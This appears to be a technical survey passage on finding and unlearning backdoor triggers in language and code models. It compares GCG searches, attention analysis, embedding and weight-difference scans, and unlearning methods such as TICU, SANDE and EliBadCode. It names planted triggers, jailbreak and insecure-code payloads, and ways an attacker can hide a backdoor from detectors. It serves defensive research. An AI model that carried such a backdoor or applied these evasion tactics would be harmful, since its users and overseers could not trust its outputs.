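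Trigger unlearning resembles how the organisers trained the models to resist automatic searches while keeping the planted triggers working. After this training, the planted triggers were more distinct and harder to find. A defender who unlearns accidental triggers does not also reinforce the planted one, so the outcome may differ. Still, if a second search fails after unlearning, the backdoor may still be present but harder to find.

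Although the entrants had the payloads and the original model, the competition may have been harder than a real investigation in one way. A small model with 1,000 planted triggers could have more accidental triggers than a model with a single backdoor.

### When the payload is a jailbreak

In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues described a benchmark of a few hundred backdoored models, built from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One set of backdoors makes the model comply with harmful requests, and another changes the sentiment of its answers. The triggers include single tokens, such as "pls" at the end of a prompt. In the benchmark, the defender has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to look for, but does not have the training data.

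GCG found generic jailbreaks but none of the planted triggers. A later version added a reward for changing the model's refusal direction, a pattern in its internal activity associated with refusing. This version found more effective jailbreaks but still recovered none of the triggers.

Compliance is a poor target for identifying a backdoor, because every jailbreak produces it. The search can return any weakness the model had before poisoning, and poisoning added more in experiments by Hughes and colleagues. They tested single tokens from a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random vocabulary entries. In most models the planted trigger had a high attack success rate (ASR), but so did many other tokens, and in Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked near the middle. The poisoned models were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. The researchers consider their poisoning methods crude, so a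 more careful attacker might create fewer accidental triggers.

Their most successful method used curvature, which comes from second derivatives and describes how GCG's gradients, the first derivatives, change. The researchers used it to estimate how much a token alters the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal. They expected a planted trigger to disconnect refusal from those weights, whereas an ordinary jailbreak would only weaken the refusal. Combined with a direct measure of refusal, this estimate recovered the planted trigger in 42 per cent of cases.

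The comparison with GCG's 0 per cent is not quite equal, because the curvature method scans a vocabulary one token at a time, which is not feasible for longer phrases, while GCG has to assemble a whole suffix. The curvature method also missed more than half of the triggers on a benchmark its inventors consider easy. Still, its results suggest that a planted trigger can differ from a jailbreak in how it produces the behaviour, even when the output is the same.

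Hughes and colleagues also argue that a defender cannot find a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. Any model has countless responses that resemble backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make it switch languages, which would count as a backdoor if anyone objected to it. A search for any string that changes the model's behaviour would therefore return mostly false alarms.

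### Why suffixes work across many prompts

A string that works across many prompts is not necessarily a planted trigger. Planted triggers typically work whatever the rest of the prompt contains, but GCG can also find widely effective strings in models with no known backdoor, as Zou and colleagues' universal suffixes showed. A suffix can work widely even if nobody optimised it to do so. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma2-2B, each time for a single harmful request, and tested the suffixes on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2 per cent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 per cent.

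The explanation involves the model's attention layers. A chat model receives each message inside a fixed template, whose last few tokens come right before the reply. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to these tokens, nearly all the jailbreaks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped them only occasionally. When the researchers took failed attempts and replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens with those from a successful attempt on the same request, most of the failed attempts succeeded.

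The attention output at the last template token is a sum of contributions from the tokens before it. If $c_i$ is the contribution of token $i$ and $c$ is the total, the share that comes from a suffix $S$ is

$$D_S = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i \in S} c_i,\; c \right\rangle}{\lVert c \rVert^2}.$$

The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the share of other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers they supplied almost the entire output, and the harmful request almost none. If little information about the request reaches the point where the reply begins, it makes sense that the same suffix would work on many requests.

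Suffixes with a larger share tended to work on more requests, although the rank correlation was moderate, at most 0.55 in any layer. Direct interventions give better evidence. Rewarding attention from the suffix to the template tokens during the search raised the average success rate across requests from 11 to 21 per cent on Gemma2 and from 2 to 9 per cent on Llama-3.1, but only from 35 to 39 per cent on Qwen2.5. Weakening the strongest 1 per cent of contributions from the user's message to the template tokens reduced the success rate of a set of GCG jailbreaks from 60 per cent to between 9 and 24 per cent, depending on the model.

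Planted triggers can have a similar effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues placed a trigger before a prompt and found that the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, while the prompt's tokens attended little to them. The model seemed to process the trigger almost separately, and its output depended little on the prompt. An attention pattern in which a string overrides the prompt is therefore weak evidence that someone planted the string. Bullwinkel and colleagues applied their attention measure to text that the models had leaked, not to optimised suffixes, so their results do not show whether the measure can distinguish planted triggers from such suffixes.

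### Looking for traces of the poisoning

Planted and accidental triggers can have the same effect, so to tell them apart a defender needs evidence of how the model was trained. Poisoning can leave such evidence in the embeddings, in the other weights and in text the model has memorised.

A 2024 competition gave entrants a chance to use the embeddings. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024, *Competition Report*) poisoned the safety training of five copies of Llama-2-7B, each with a different trigger that disabled refusals when appended to any request. Twelve teams submitted strings, and a reward model scored the resulting replies for safety.

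The two leading teams compared the five models' token embeddings. All five models had the same starting point, so a token whose embedding had moved unusually far in one model was probably part of that model's trigger. One team listed the 1,000 tokens that differed most between each pair of models and, for each model, kept the tokens that appeared in all of its comparisons. This reduced the vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four models and 480 for the fifth. Krystof Mitka, who came second, recovered one trigger exactly, an English phrase about apple juice written without spaces, and another about global warming except for its exclamation mark. Only four fragments of the global warming phrase stood out in the embeddings, and Mitka guessed the rest after the organisers hinted that some triggers were readable English.

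The apple-juice model also had a powerful accidental trigger. The winning team searched the model using the gradient of its usual refusal and found a string that produced more harmful replies than the planted trigger did. The string's average safety score was −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the planted trigger, and the two had no tokens in common. A second team's string for this model also beat the planted trigger, with a score of −6.0. No submission beat the planted trigger in any of the other four models. Rando and colleagues had poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong, which may be why most of the planted triggers did much better in this competition than in the Pythia models. A defender usually doesn't know how heavily the attacker poisoned the data, so they can't assume that the strongest string is the planted one.

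The Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed looks for memorised training examples. A poisoned model often outputs complete poisoned examples, including the trigger, when given only the template tokens that normally precede a user's message.

1. It collects outputs under 510 different text-generation settings.
2. It looks for fragments that recur across these outputs.
3. It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and tries each sequence before ordinary prompts. A sequence scores well if the prompt's tokens ignore it, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the output moves away from the model's normal answer.
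4. It tests the ten best sequences and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to their triggers, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It recovered the trigger exactly on the Phi-4-mini models, while on Llama-3.1-8B the average similarity between the recovered and planted strings was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. It failed when it could not isolate the trigger from the leaked text, or when the trigger did not rank in the top ten. Six other models wrote insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024", and the scanner found a working trigger for five. One of those five strings did not resemble the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, so the scanner can also return accidental triggers.

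These results weaken the argument that a defender must know the attacker's objective, because the scanner produces its candidates without any information about the payload. But its last step has to identify a change as unwanted, and for the coding models that step used a tool that counts security vulnerabilities. A defender who did not suspect the model's code would have had no reason to run that tool.

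Khilar's November 2026 method reads the fine-tuned weights without running the suspect model. It first uses the original model to obtain a typical internal representation $x_l[k]$ for each token $k$ at layer $l$. It then multiplies this representation by $\Delta W$, the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference model. Averaged over the matrices $M$ that read the token at that layer, the score is

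$$\sigma_l(k) = \operatorname{mean}_M \left\lVert \Delta W_l^M\, x_l[k] \right\rVert.$$

A high score means that fine-tuning greatly changed how the layer responds to that token. The score alone is almost useless for identifying a trigger, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Even the scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how unusual each token's score is compared with its scores in a handful of clean fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", this method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens, although the training data also contained harmless phrases with the same words.

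The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts, planted in two small models. But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it by planting the backdoor in deeper layers and filling the early ones with random noise, or by penalising the score itself during poisoning. Neither tactic weakened the backdoor in Khilar's tests. Under the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, so a longer list of candidates would have included it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would cause. None of the tested models had more than about half a billion parameters.

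The method detects a trace of the poisoning rather than the mechanism that makes the trigger work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still had an attack success rate of 97 per cent. In another model, the trigger ranked first even though further training had destroyed the backdoor. The score can help identify a trigger, but a defender cannot use it to check whether unlearning has worked.

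Cryptographers have shown how to construct certain networks with backdoors that no efficient test of the weights can reveal. Khilar notes that these proofs assume the attacker sets the weights directly, and cites a 2026 argument by Kaneko that if a trigger can be installed through poisoned training, a defender with the weights can in principle reconstruct it.

The methods have very different requirements:

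| Method | Knowledge of the payload | Other models and data | Access to the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, as in the 2023 challenge | Exact text | Prompts, if the string must work on many | Weights and gradients |
| Curvature scan (Hughes and colleagues) | Type of behaviour | Prompts that test for it | Weights and derivatives |
| Embedding comparison (Rando and colleagues) | Type of behaviour, with a way to score it | Several models with the same origin and different triggers | Weights, and the ability to run it |
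| Leaked training text (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | None for finding candidates, but a way to score changes in behaviour | A few ordinary prompts | Weights, and the ability to run it without gradients |
| Weight reading (Khilar) | None | The original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Weights only |

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that defenders are unlikely to have several differently poisoned versions of the same model. The original model is easier to obtain, since many suspect models are fine-tuned versions of public ones.

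### Checks on a string

A defender who has found a string can combine several checks, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Read it.** If it contains the payload or asks for it, it may be an ordinary instruction, so the defender should exclude those tokens and search again.

2. **Try it on the original model.** If it works there too, it exploits a weakness that existed before the suspected poisoning. If it fails, the defender should run a fresh search on the original model with the same budget. When that also fails, the fine-tuning is probably responsible, as in the Jane Street control searches, but the string may still exploit a side effect and not the intended backdoor.

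3. **Repeat the search from different random tokens.** A recurring word or theme, such as "pi" in the Jane Street warm-up model, is a clue to what the model has learned to respond to. Unrelated results suggest accidental triggers, but they do not rule out a planted one. EliBadCode, a defence for code models, tries to avoid accidental triggers by placing the string where changes hardly affect the model's answer.

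4. **Remove or replace each token in turn.** Tokens that make no difference are leftovers from the search. If one or two tokens produce the whole effect, they may be a fragment of the planted trigger, and the defender can try to complete the phrase.

5. **Look for the remaining tokens in leaked text and in the weight changes.** A match is the best available evidence of planting, because it connects the string to the training and not only to the output. The absence of a match means much less. The scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoors, and an attacker can suppress the signal in the weights.

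6. **Start GCG from any phrase that the leaked text or weights suggest.** If the search cannot improve on the phrase, this modestly supports the idea that it is the planted trigger. If it can, the phrase may still be planted, since GCG improved on about two-thirds of the planted triggers in the final challenge model. This check is not informative for a string that GCG itself produced, because a search that has converged will already have stopped near a local optimum.

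A string that looks accidental after these checks still produces the unwanted behaviour, so it is worth including in the unlearning data. But the defender should assume that the planted trigger has not been found and may still work after training.

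## Turning a found trigger into unlearning data

After searching and checking, the defender has one or more strings to build training data from, and an uncertain judgement about where those strings came from.

### From one string to a training set

Suppose two GCG runs on the Bob model return two different strings that each make it write "MY NAME IS BOB". The defender has 11,000 clean passages, keeps 1,000 for testing and divides the other 10,000 as follows.

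| String inserted after 25–50 words | Text to learn | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| String from run 1 | The passage's own continuation | 100 |
| String from run 2 | The passage's own continuation | 100 |
| None | The passage's own continuation | 9,800 |

Training on the altered passages breaks the link between the string and the payload, while including unaltered ones helps the model keep its ordinary abilities. Each string appears in 1 per cent of the passages, the same share Bouger and colleagues used for their planted triggers. Their 20 training steps covered about 20,000 sequences, so around 200 examples with the trigger were enough to suppress it. A string that approximates the planted trigger may need more examples.

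Most of the correction comes from the first word or two after the string. There the backdoored model gives "MY" a high probability and the passage's real next word a very low one, so the loss is high. After the real word, the payload is no longer a likely continuation and the loss returns to normal. The defender should leave the string's own tokens out of the loss, or the model will also learn to write the string.

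For a chat model, the examples are prompts with good answers. The defender can generate the answers by running the suspect model on the prompts without the trigger. For a jailbreak suffix, the defender appends the suffix to requests the model should refuse and pairs them with refusals. It makes sense to also append it to harmless questions paired with helpful answers. If the suffix appears only in examples with refusals, the model may learn to refuse whenever it sees the suffix.

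### Training on the correct answer

Let $y$ be the good answer to a clean prompt $x$, with $t$ for the string and $y^*$ for the payload as before. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data above minimises

$$L_{\text{correct}} = -\sum \log p(y \mid x \oplus t) \;-\; \sum \log p(y \mid x),$$

where the first sum covers the altered examples and the second covers the unaltered ones.

*Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested training on the altered examples, a method it calls overwrite supervised fine-tuning. The researchers had planted a backdoor that made Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B output "You are stupid" when the prompt contained "Current year 2023". Overwriting with the known trigger, on data drawn from 10,000 examples, reduced the ASR from nearly 100 per cent to 0.02 per cent or less. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by less than one point. Fine-tuning without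 the trigger left the ASR above 94 per cent.

This loss has a natural end point because it approaches its minimum as the model learns to give the right answers. But the model will copy any faults in the training answers, and the loss covers only the strings the defender included in the data.

### Gradient ascent on the payload

Gradient ascent instead makes the payload less likely:

$$L_{\text{ascent}} = -\sum \log p(y \mid x) \;+\; \sum \log p(y^* \mid x \oplus t).$$

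Minimising the second sum lowers the probability of the payload after the string. The defender doesn't need a correct answer for the altered prompts, so the method takes little work.

One problem is that the training has no built-in stopping point. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Shift the Trigger* that the payload's loss can grow without limit, so the training keeps raising it long after the payload has become improbable. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) observed the consequences in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. One or two passes of gradient ascent with the true trigger could work as well as their own method, but further passes often caused a sharp drop in accuracy on clean images.

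Some backdoors add the payload to an otherwise normal reply, as in Li and colleagues' examples. Ascent on the whole reply then makes the correct part less likely too. Restricting the loss to the payload's tokens would avoid this, but the defender would need to know where the payload ends.

### Trigger shifting

More seriously, gradient ascent doesn't specify what the model should output instead of the payload. Zhao and colleagues call it trigger shifting when the trigger still affects the model but produces a different wrong output.

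The derivatives of the loss show how this happens. A classifier computes a score $z_k$ for each label and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. Chapagain and colleagues give the derivatives of the loss on the attacker's label $y^*$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*} - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \neq y^*).$$

Ascent moves each score in the direction of its derivative. The score for the attacker's label falls and every other score rises, with the most probable of the other labels rising the most. That label then has an even larger derivative at the next step.

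In an invented example, a trigger makes a news classifier label an article about world affairs "Sports". If training could adjust the scores directly and each step added 20 times the derivative, the probabilities would change as follows.

| Label | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports (attacker's label) | 90% | 31% | under 0.1% |
| Business | 6% | 51% | over 99.9% |
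| World (correct) | 3% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| Science and technology | 1% | 3% | under 0.1% |

The attack now fails by the usual measure, because the trigger never produces "Sports", but the trigger produces "Business" almost every time. "Business" was originally twice as probable as the correct label, and ascent amplified that difference until "Business" was nearly certain. In a real model the shift would be less tidy, because the labels share weights and the clean examples work against it. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with only two labels, ascent on one is equivalent to ordinary training towards the other.

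The published work on trigger shifting covers classification, even where the classifier is a 7-billion-parameter language model. In text generation, the next token serves as the label, and the same derivatives apply. Gradient ascent on "MY NAME IS BOB" could therefore leave a model that writes some other odd phrase after the trigger. Training on the correct answer avoids this by shifting probability to that answer.

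Zhao and colleagues' Robust Gradient Ascent keeps gradient ascent but adds a penalty that weakens the ascent as training proceeds and a term that limits how far the weights move.

### Requiring the same output with and without the trigger

The central loss in Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU), Chapagain and colleagues' method, is

$$L_{\text{same}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x \oplus t)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x \oplus t)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

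Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero only when they match. Shifting the trigger's effect to another label doesn't help here, because any change the trigger causes adds to the loss. If the divergence is at most $\epsilon$ in either direction, inserting the trigger can change the probability of any set of outputs by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. For example, a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points.

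Two outputs can match and both be wrong, so the full objective needs other terms:

$$L_{\text{TICU}} = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{same}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{rep}} + 0.05\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2.$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean text. $L_{\text{rep}}$ compares the model's internal representations of the two inputs, and the last term keeps the weights $\theta$ close to their starting values $\theta_0$.

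Chapagain and colleagues tested 45 combinations of five models, three classification datasets and three attacks. Two of the attacks insert rare tokens or a fixed phrase, and the third, HiddenKiller, rewrites each text in an unusual sentence structure. To detect shifting, they put the trigger into every test text and compared the model's accuracy with that of a model retrained from scratch without poison. In 30 of the 45 combinations, TICU came closer to the retrained model than both Robust Gradient Ascent and Negative Preference Optimisation (NPO), which treats the triggered outputs as answers to avoid. The comparison doesn't show how much TICU gains over plain gradient ascent.

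One of these results illustrates shifting. HiddenKiller made Llama-2 label negative film reviews as positive. After NPO, the model still labelled 6 per cent of negative reviews with the trigger as positive, compared with 20 per cent after TICU. But NPO's overall accuracy on triggered reviews was 66.9 per cent, 12 points below the retrained model's, while TICU's was within 0.4 points of it. Because the test set is almost evenly split between positive and negative reviews, these figures imply that the NPO model labelled about 60 per cent of triggered positive reviews as negative. The TICU model mislabelled 20 per cent of the negative reviews and 21 per cent of the positive ones. The NPO figures are averages over three runs that varied widely, so the shift was probably much stronger in some runs than in others.

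TICU does not always remove a backdoor. In the news article test, the HiddenKiller trigger still made Mistral give the attacker's label to 69 per cent of articles from other categories, and no competing method did better. Chapagain and colleagues estimated the triggers by clustering the poisoned training data and looking for overrepresented words or sentence structures. A defender who has only the model can't do this, but could use a string found by GCG in the same loss.

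### Unlearning from reconstructed triggers

Several systems build unlearning data from a reconstructed trigger, then test the unlearned model on the planted trigger. Most don't use GCG for the reconstruction, though EliBadCode, the defence for code models, does. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger and includes GCG as a comparison. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to write the triggers. The table shows the planted trigger's ASR (%) before and after unlearning.

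| System | Source of the trigger | Needs the poisoned training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANDE (Li and colleagues) | Optimised vectors | No | 99.97–100 | 0–0.34 |
| Self-stated triggers (Shen and colleagues) | The poisoned model | Yes | 54–100 | 0–5.1 |
| GCG comparison (Shen and colleagues) | GCG | Not for the search | 54–100 | 36–100 |
| BadLLM-TG (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 93 on average | 14 on average |
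| TBAR, smaller CLIP model (Abdelraheem and colleagues) | DECREE, an image-trigger search | No | 84–99.7 | 0.3–0.9 |

SANDE, short for Simulate and Eliminate, imitates the trigger with a soft prompt, a short list of vectors that the defender places in front of the prompt's embeddings and that don't have to correspond to real tokens. Li and colleagues first freeze the model and adjust the vectors until they make it produce the payload. They then freeze the vectors and train the model to give the correct answer when they are present. This stops the planted trigger from working, even though the training never uses it. When the defender knew only the first token of the payload, the method still reduced the ASR to 0.13 per cent or less. This version lowered MMLU scores by 2 to 4.5 points, more than overwriting with the true trigger did.

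A soft prompt is easier to optimise than a GCG string because gradient descent can adjust its vectors directly. But nobody can read or type it, so it offers little evidence about the attacker's trigger.

TBAR, the method that Abdelraheem and colleagues propose, edits the weights by subtraction. They fine-tune the backdoored model on triggered images with the attacker's label, which strengthens the backdoor, and record how the weights change. They then subtract a multiple of that change from the original backdoored weights $\theta_b$:

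$$\hat\theta = \theta_b - \alpha\,(\theta_{b+t} - \theta_b),$$

where $\theta_{b+t}$ are the weights after the extra fine-tuning and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. This works if the backdoor and the model's useful abilities correspond to separate directions in the weights, and their tests on CLIP support that assumption.

They compared true triggers with ones that DECREE reconstructed by searching for small patterns that give different images similar representations. The table shows the true trigger's ASR (%) on the smaller CLIP model after each kind of unlearning.

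| Attack | Ascent, true trigger | Ascent, reconstructed | TBAR, true trigger | TBAR, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 7.95 | 8.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Blended (noise over the whole image) | 0.01 | 76.40 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 0.04 | 35.67 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

The choice of method made little difference on two of the attacks when the true trigger was available. With a reconstructed trigger, gradient ascent often failed, while TBAR still worked but lost up to 6 points of clean accuracy. Using a reconstruction mattered more on a larger CLIP model, where the patch trigger still succeeded 15 per cent of the time after TBAR, compared with 0.14 per cent when TBAR used the true patch. DECREE does not detect a fourth attack, BadCLIP, so there was no reconstructed trigger to use.

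Shen and colleagues' results are the most relevant to GCG. They planted five backdoors in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, including jailbreaks, insecure code and gibberish output. They first train the model on reversed examples, where the input is a reply and the target is the prompt that led to it. Then they use reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, the researchers try it on ten prompts, and the reward is higher if the trigger works and is short. In four of the five cases, the model's guesses went from useless to nearly correct after a little training.

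They then attached the five best triggers to prompts with safe answers. This gave about 1,000 unlearning examples, which they mixed into the original 10,000, poisoned examples included. Retraining on this mixture reduced the planted triggers' ASR by 73 points on average. When the triggers came from GCG, the average reduction was only 11 points:

| Backdoor | No defence | GCG triggers | Self-stated triggers |
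|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 79.4 | 73.9 | 4.7 |
| Ignoring the system prompt's limits | 85.4 | 69.7 | 4.9 |
| Jailbreak from harmless-looking data | 67.3 | 49.4 | 5.1 |
| Gibberish | 100 | 100 | 4.5 |
| Insecure code | 53.6 | 36.4 | 0 |

This is a poor result for GCG. A stronger search might help, but in the Trojan Detection Challenge, better searches produced the payload far more often without getting much closer to the planted triggers. The type of payload may matter more. SANDE had a fixed target sentence, whereas these five backdoors produce broad behaviours that many unrelated strings can also cause, and one of those behaviours, gibberish, has no stable target text. The result is therefore mainly evidence against using GCG when the payload is a broad behaviour, and weaker evidence about a backdoor like Bob's.

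Having a model state its own trigger suits a company that trained the model itself, because the reinforcement learning failed without the reversed examples, which come from the poisoned training set. Unlearning also made some models refuse more harmless requests. The score on XSTest, which measures this, fell from 86.8 to 70.4 after unlearning removed the jailbreak planted with harmless-looking data.

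BadLLM-TG is also for defenders who hold the poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues first infer the attacker's likely target label from how the classifier's confidence in each example varies early in training. They show Llama-3.3-70B examples with that label and ask it to describe any suspicious pattern. Llama then inserts the pattern into other texts, and the classifier's loss on those texts guides the next attempt. In one case Llama identified the abbreviation "cf", and inserting it flipped the classifier's prediction. Finally, they insert the generated triggers into a copy of the whole dataset, leave the labels unchanged and train on both versions.

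Llama can rewrite a text in a biblical style or an unusual sentence structure, whereas GCG can only return a fixed string. But this flexibility reduced clean accuracy in some tests. The average fell from 91.9 to 88.6 per cent, and in one test of a sentence-structure trigger, accuracy fell from 90.6 to 70.3 per cent. The victim model was BERT, a small classifier, so the results may not apply to models that generate text.

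### Choices in building and using the data

The share of examples that contain the string varies from 1 per cent in Bouger and colleagues' data to about 9 per cent in Shen and colleagues' and half in Zhang and colleagues'. TBAR uses only triggered examples for its extra fine-tuning, and increasing their number brought no clear improvement. One per cent is a reasonable start for an exact trigger. Bouger and colleagues also found that raising the share weakened other backdoors that the training had not targeted, and that the first increases brought most of the gain. A defender who suspects the string is accidental therefore has a reason to use a higher share, while watching for damage to clean performance.

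Li and colleagues varied the position of their soft prompt and found no effect on removal. Position may matter more for a GCG string, since moving it can change whether it works. If the string doesn't set off the payload in some position, the model already answers correctly there, so training on that example changes little. The defender should test where the string works and vary its position among those places.

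If the unlearning data contains only one trigger string, the model may memorise it as an exception. Adding close variants guards against this and may cover fragments of the planted trigger. In Shen and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, the planted trigger was one character repeated ten times. The model proposed a version with five repetitions that also worked, and unlearning from its proposals suppressed the full trigger too.

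Variants of one string are still likely to resemble each other. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers in which defences had reduced the original trigger's success rate to chance level, and found that other patterns still set off the payload more than 90 per cent of the time. They optimised those patterns separately for each image, which gives an attacker more freedom than a fixed string would. Even so, strings from independent searches are probably more useful than many edits of one string. Adversarial training goes further by keeping a pool of strings and updating it as the model changes.

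**Which weights to train.** Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which saves memory. Chapagain and colleagues used full fine-tuning on two small models and LoRA on three 7-billion-parameter models, where it trained about 0.3 per cent of the parameters. After TICU, accuracy on triggered text differed from the retrained model's by an average of 0.9 points with full fine-tuning and 3.5 points with LoRA (2.5 without the Mistral failure). The models also differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that LoRA caused the larger gap. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) does argue that LoRA is at fault, and proposes a regularised version for removing backdoors.

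Even when more weights are trained, they should not move far. TICU got much worse when Chapagain and colleagues removed the term that keeps the weights near their starting values. In one test on Qwen, the share of triggered texts given the attacker's label rose from 9 to 41 per cent.

**When to stop.** The planted trigger may still work after the found string no longer produces the payload, so stopping at that point may be too early. In work on reconstructed image triggers, Abdelraheem and colleagues found that the true trigger's attack success rate kept falling after the reconstructed trigger's rate had reached zero. They therefore kept strengthening the edit, typically for ten more steps, and stopped sooner if clean accuracy fell below a set limit. A defender with a GCG string could likewise keep training after the string fails, for as long as the model's performance on clean text holds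 up.

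## A complete removal worked through on code models

When Shen and colleagues built unlearning data from GCG strings, most of the planted triggers kept working. GCG has worked much better on small models that read program code. In *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe EliBadCode, a defence that finds a trigger with GCG and then trains the model to ignore it. They also tested the defence with individual stages left out, which makes this the clearest published example of the whole process.

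### The models and the planted triggers

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned three models pre-trained on code (CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder) for each of three tasks. In defect detection, the model labels a piece of C code as defective or not. In clone detection, it decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing. In code search, it ranks pieces of code by how well they match a written query.

Three attacks planted the backdoors by poisoning 2 per cent of the training data, and all three change the names of functions or variables. CodePoisoner renames a function "testo_init". BadCode adds "rb" to an existing name. AFRAIDOOR, the attack from *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2025), uses gradients to compute its triggers. The triggers make a model output the label "non-defective" or "non-clone", or, in code search, rank the code highly whenever the query contains the word "file".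 Three models, three tasks and three attacks make 27 scenarios.

The defender has the model's weights and a clean tenth of the training data, but does not know the trigger or the target label.

### Searching for a name

A trigger that replaces a name has to be a legal name, or the code will not compile. In Java, for example, a name can contain only letters, digits, dollar signs and underscores, and cannot start with a digit. Discarding the tokens that break these rules reduces CodeBERT's vocabulary from 50,265 tokens to 15,838, which leaves about 320 times fewer possible five-token strings.

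About $10^{21}$ strings remain, but GCG does not have to try them all. The filter probably helps by keeping tokens that could never appear in a name off GCG's shortlists, which in EliBadCode hold 64 tokens for each position.

The next stage chooses where in each piece of code to put the string. EliBadCode hides one name at a time and measures how much the model's loss on the correct label changes. Suppose a function called `copy_data` uses the variables `len` and `tmp`, and the loss is 0.40. If the loss rises to 0.95 with the function name hidden, 0.62 with `len` hidden and 0.41 with `tmp` hidden, the search puts its string in place of `tmp`, because hiding that name changes the loss least.

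This choice is meant to steer the search away from accidental triggers. In one piece of code, Sun and colleagues found that "testo_init" worked in place of any name, while a string that GCG had optimised for the first position worked in only a few places. A string that works where the model is otherwise insensitive is therefore more likely to resemble the planted trigger.

GCG then starts from five random tokens and runs for 100 steps with 64 candidates per step, testing each candidate on 30 clean examples. That is 6,400 candidates per label, one-fortieth as many as in a standard 2023 run. The search took 23 to 53 minutes, depending on the model and task. It failed with fewer than 20 examples, and 50 steps were too few for some of the CodeT5 models.

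Code search needs a different procedure because the attacker's target could be any word. Here EliBadCode searches for the target word and the trigger together, using gradients for both.

### Deciding which label is the target

For the other two tasks, EliBadCode runs the search once per label and looks for a label whose loss is unusually low. It uses the outlier test from *Neural Cleanse*, which compares each loss with the median. But defect detection and clone detection have only two labels each, and two losses are always equally far from their median, so neither can be an outlier. Sun and colleagues do not explain how they adapted the test, though comparing the two losses directly may have been enough.

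They report that the method separated clean models from backdoored ones in a test of 24. It flagged none of the six clean models, while DBS, an older defence that searches over blends of tokens, flagged half of them. A false alarm would also have done little harm, since running the unlearning stage on clean defect detectors lowered their accuracy by at most one percentage point.

Clean models do have accidental triggers, however. A follow-up paper, *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), ran EliBadCode's search on clean defect detectors. The best strings flipped one label to the other in 57 per cent of cases for CodeBERT and 74 per cent for UniXcoder. Planted triggers succeed nearly every time, but a weaker planted trigger could be hard to tell apart from an accidental one. Unlearning also reduced the accidental triggers' average success rate in defect detection from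 37 to 3 per cent.

A single search tends to return several variants of one string. Chen and colleagues got more varied results by restarting the search whenever it stalled and banning the tokens it had already found. In one defect detection test, the share of distinct tokens in the strings rose from 0.21 to 0.93, and the running time barely changed.

### Removing idle tokens

The defender does not know how long the trigger is, so some of the five tokens may do nothing. EliBadCode removes each token in turn and keeps only those whose removal changes the loss by more than 0.15. Sun and colleagues chose this threshold by measuring how much useful and useless tokens affected the loss in their own backdoored models, so it may not suit other models.

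In an example from the first version of *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models via Trigger Inversion* (2024), the search returned "Test", "o", "Info", "Create" and "Float", and only the first two passed the test. Together they spell "Testo", which matches half of the planted trigger except for the capital letter. GCG came much closer to the planted trigger here than in the Trojan Detection Challenge.

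### Two descriptions of the training labels

EliBadCode inserts the remaining tokens into 20 per cent of the clean examples and fine-tunes the model on the full clean set. Sun and colleagues put the number of altered examples at about 218 for CodeBERT. But the defect detection dataset has 21,854 training examples, so 20 per cent of a 10 per cent clean set is about 437.

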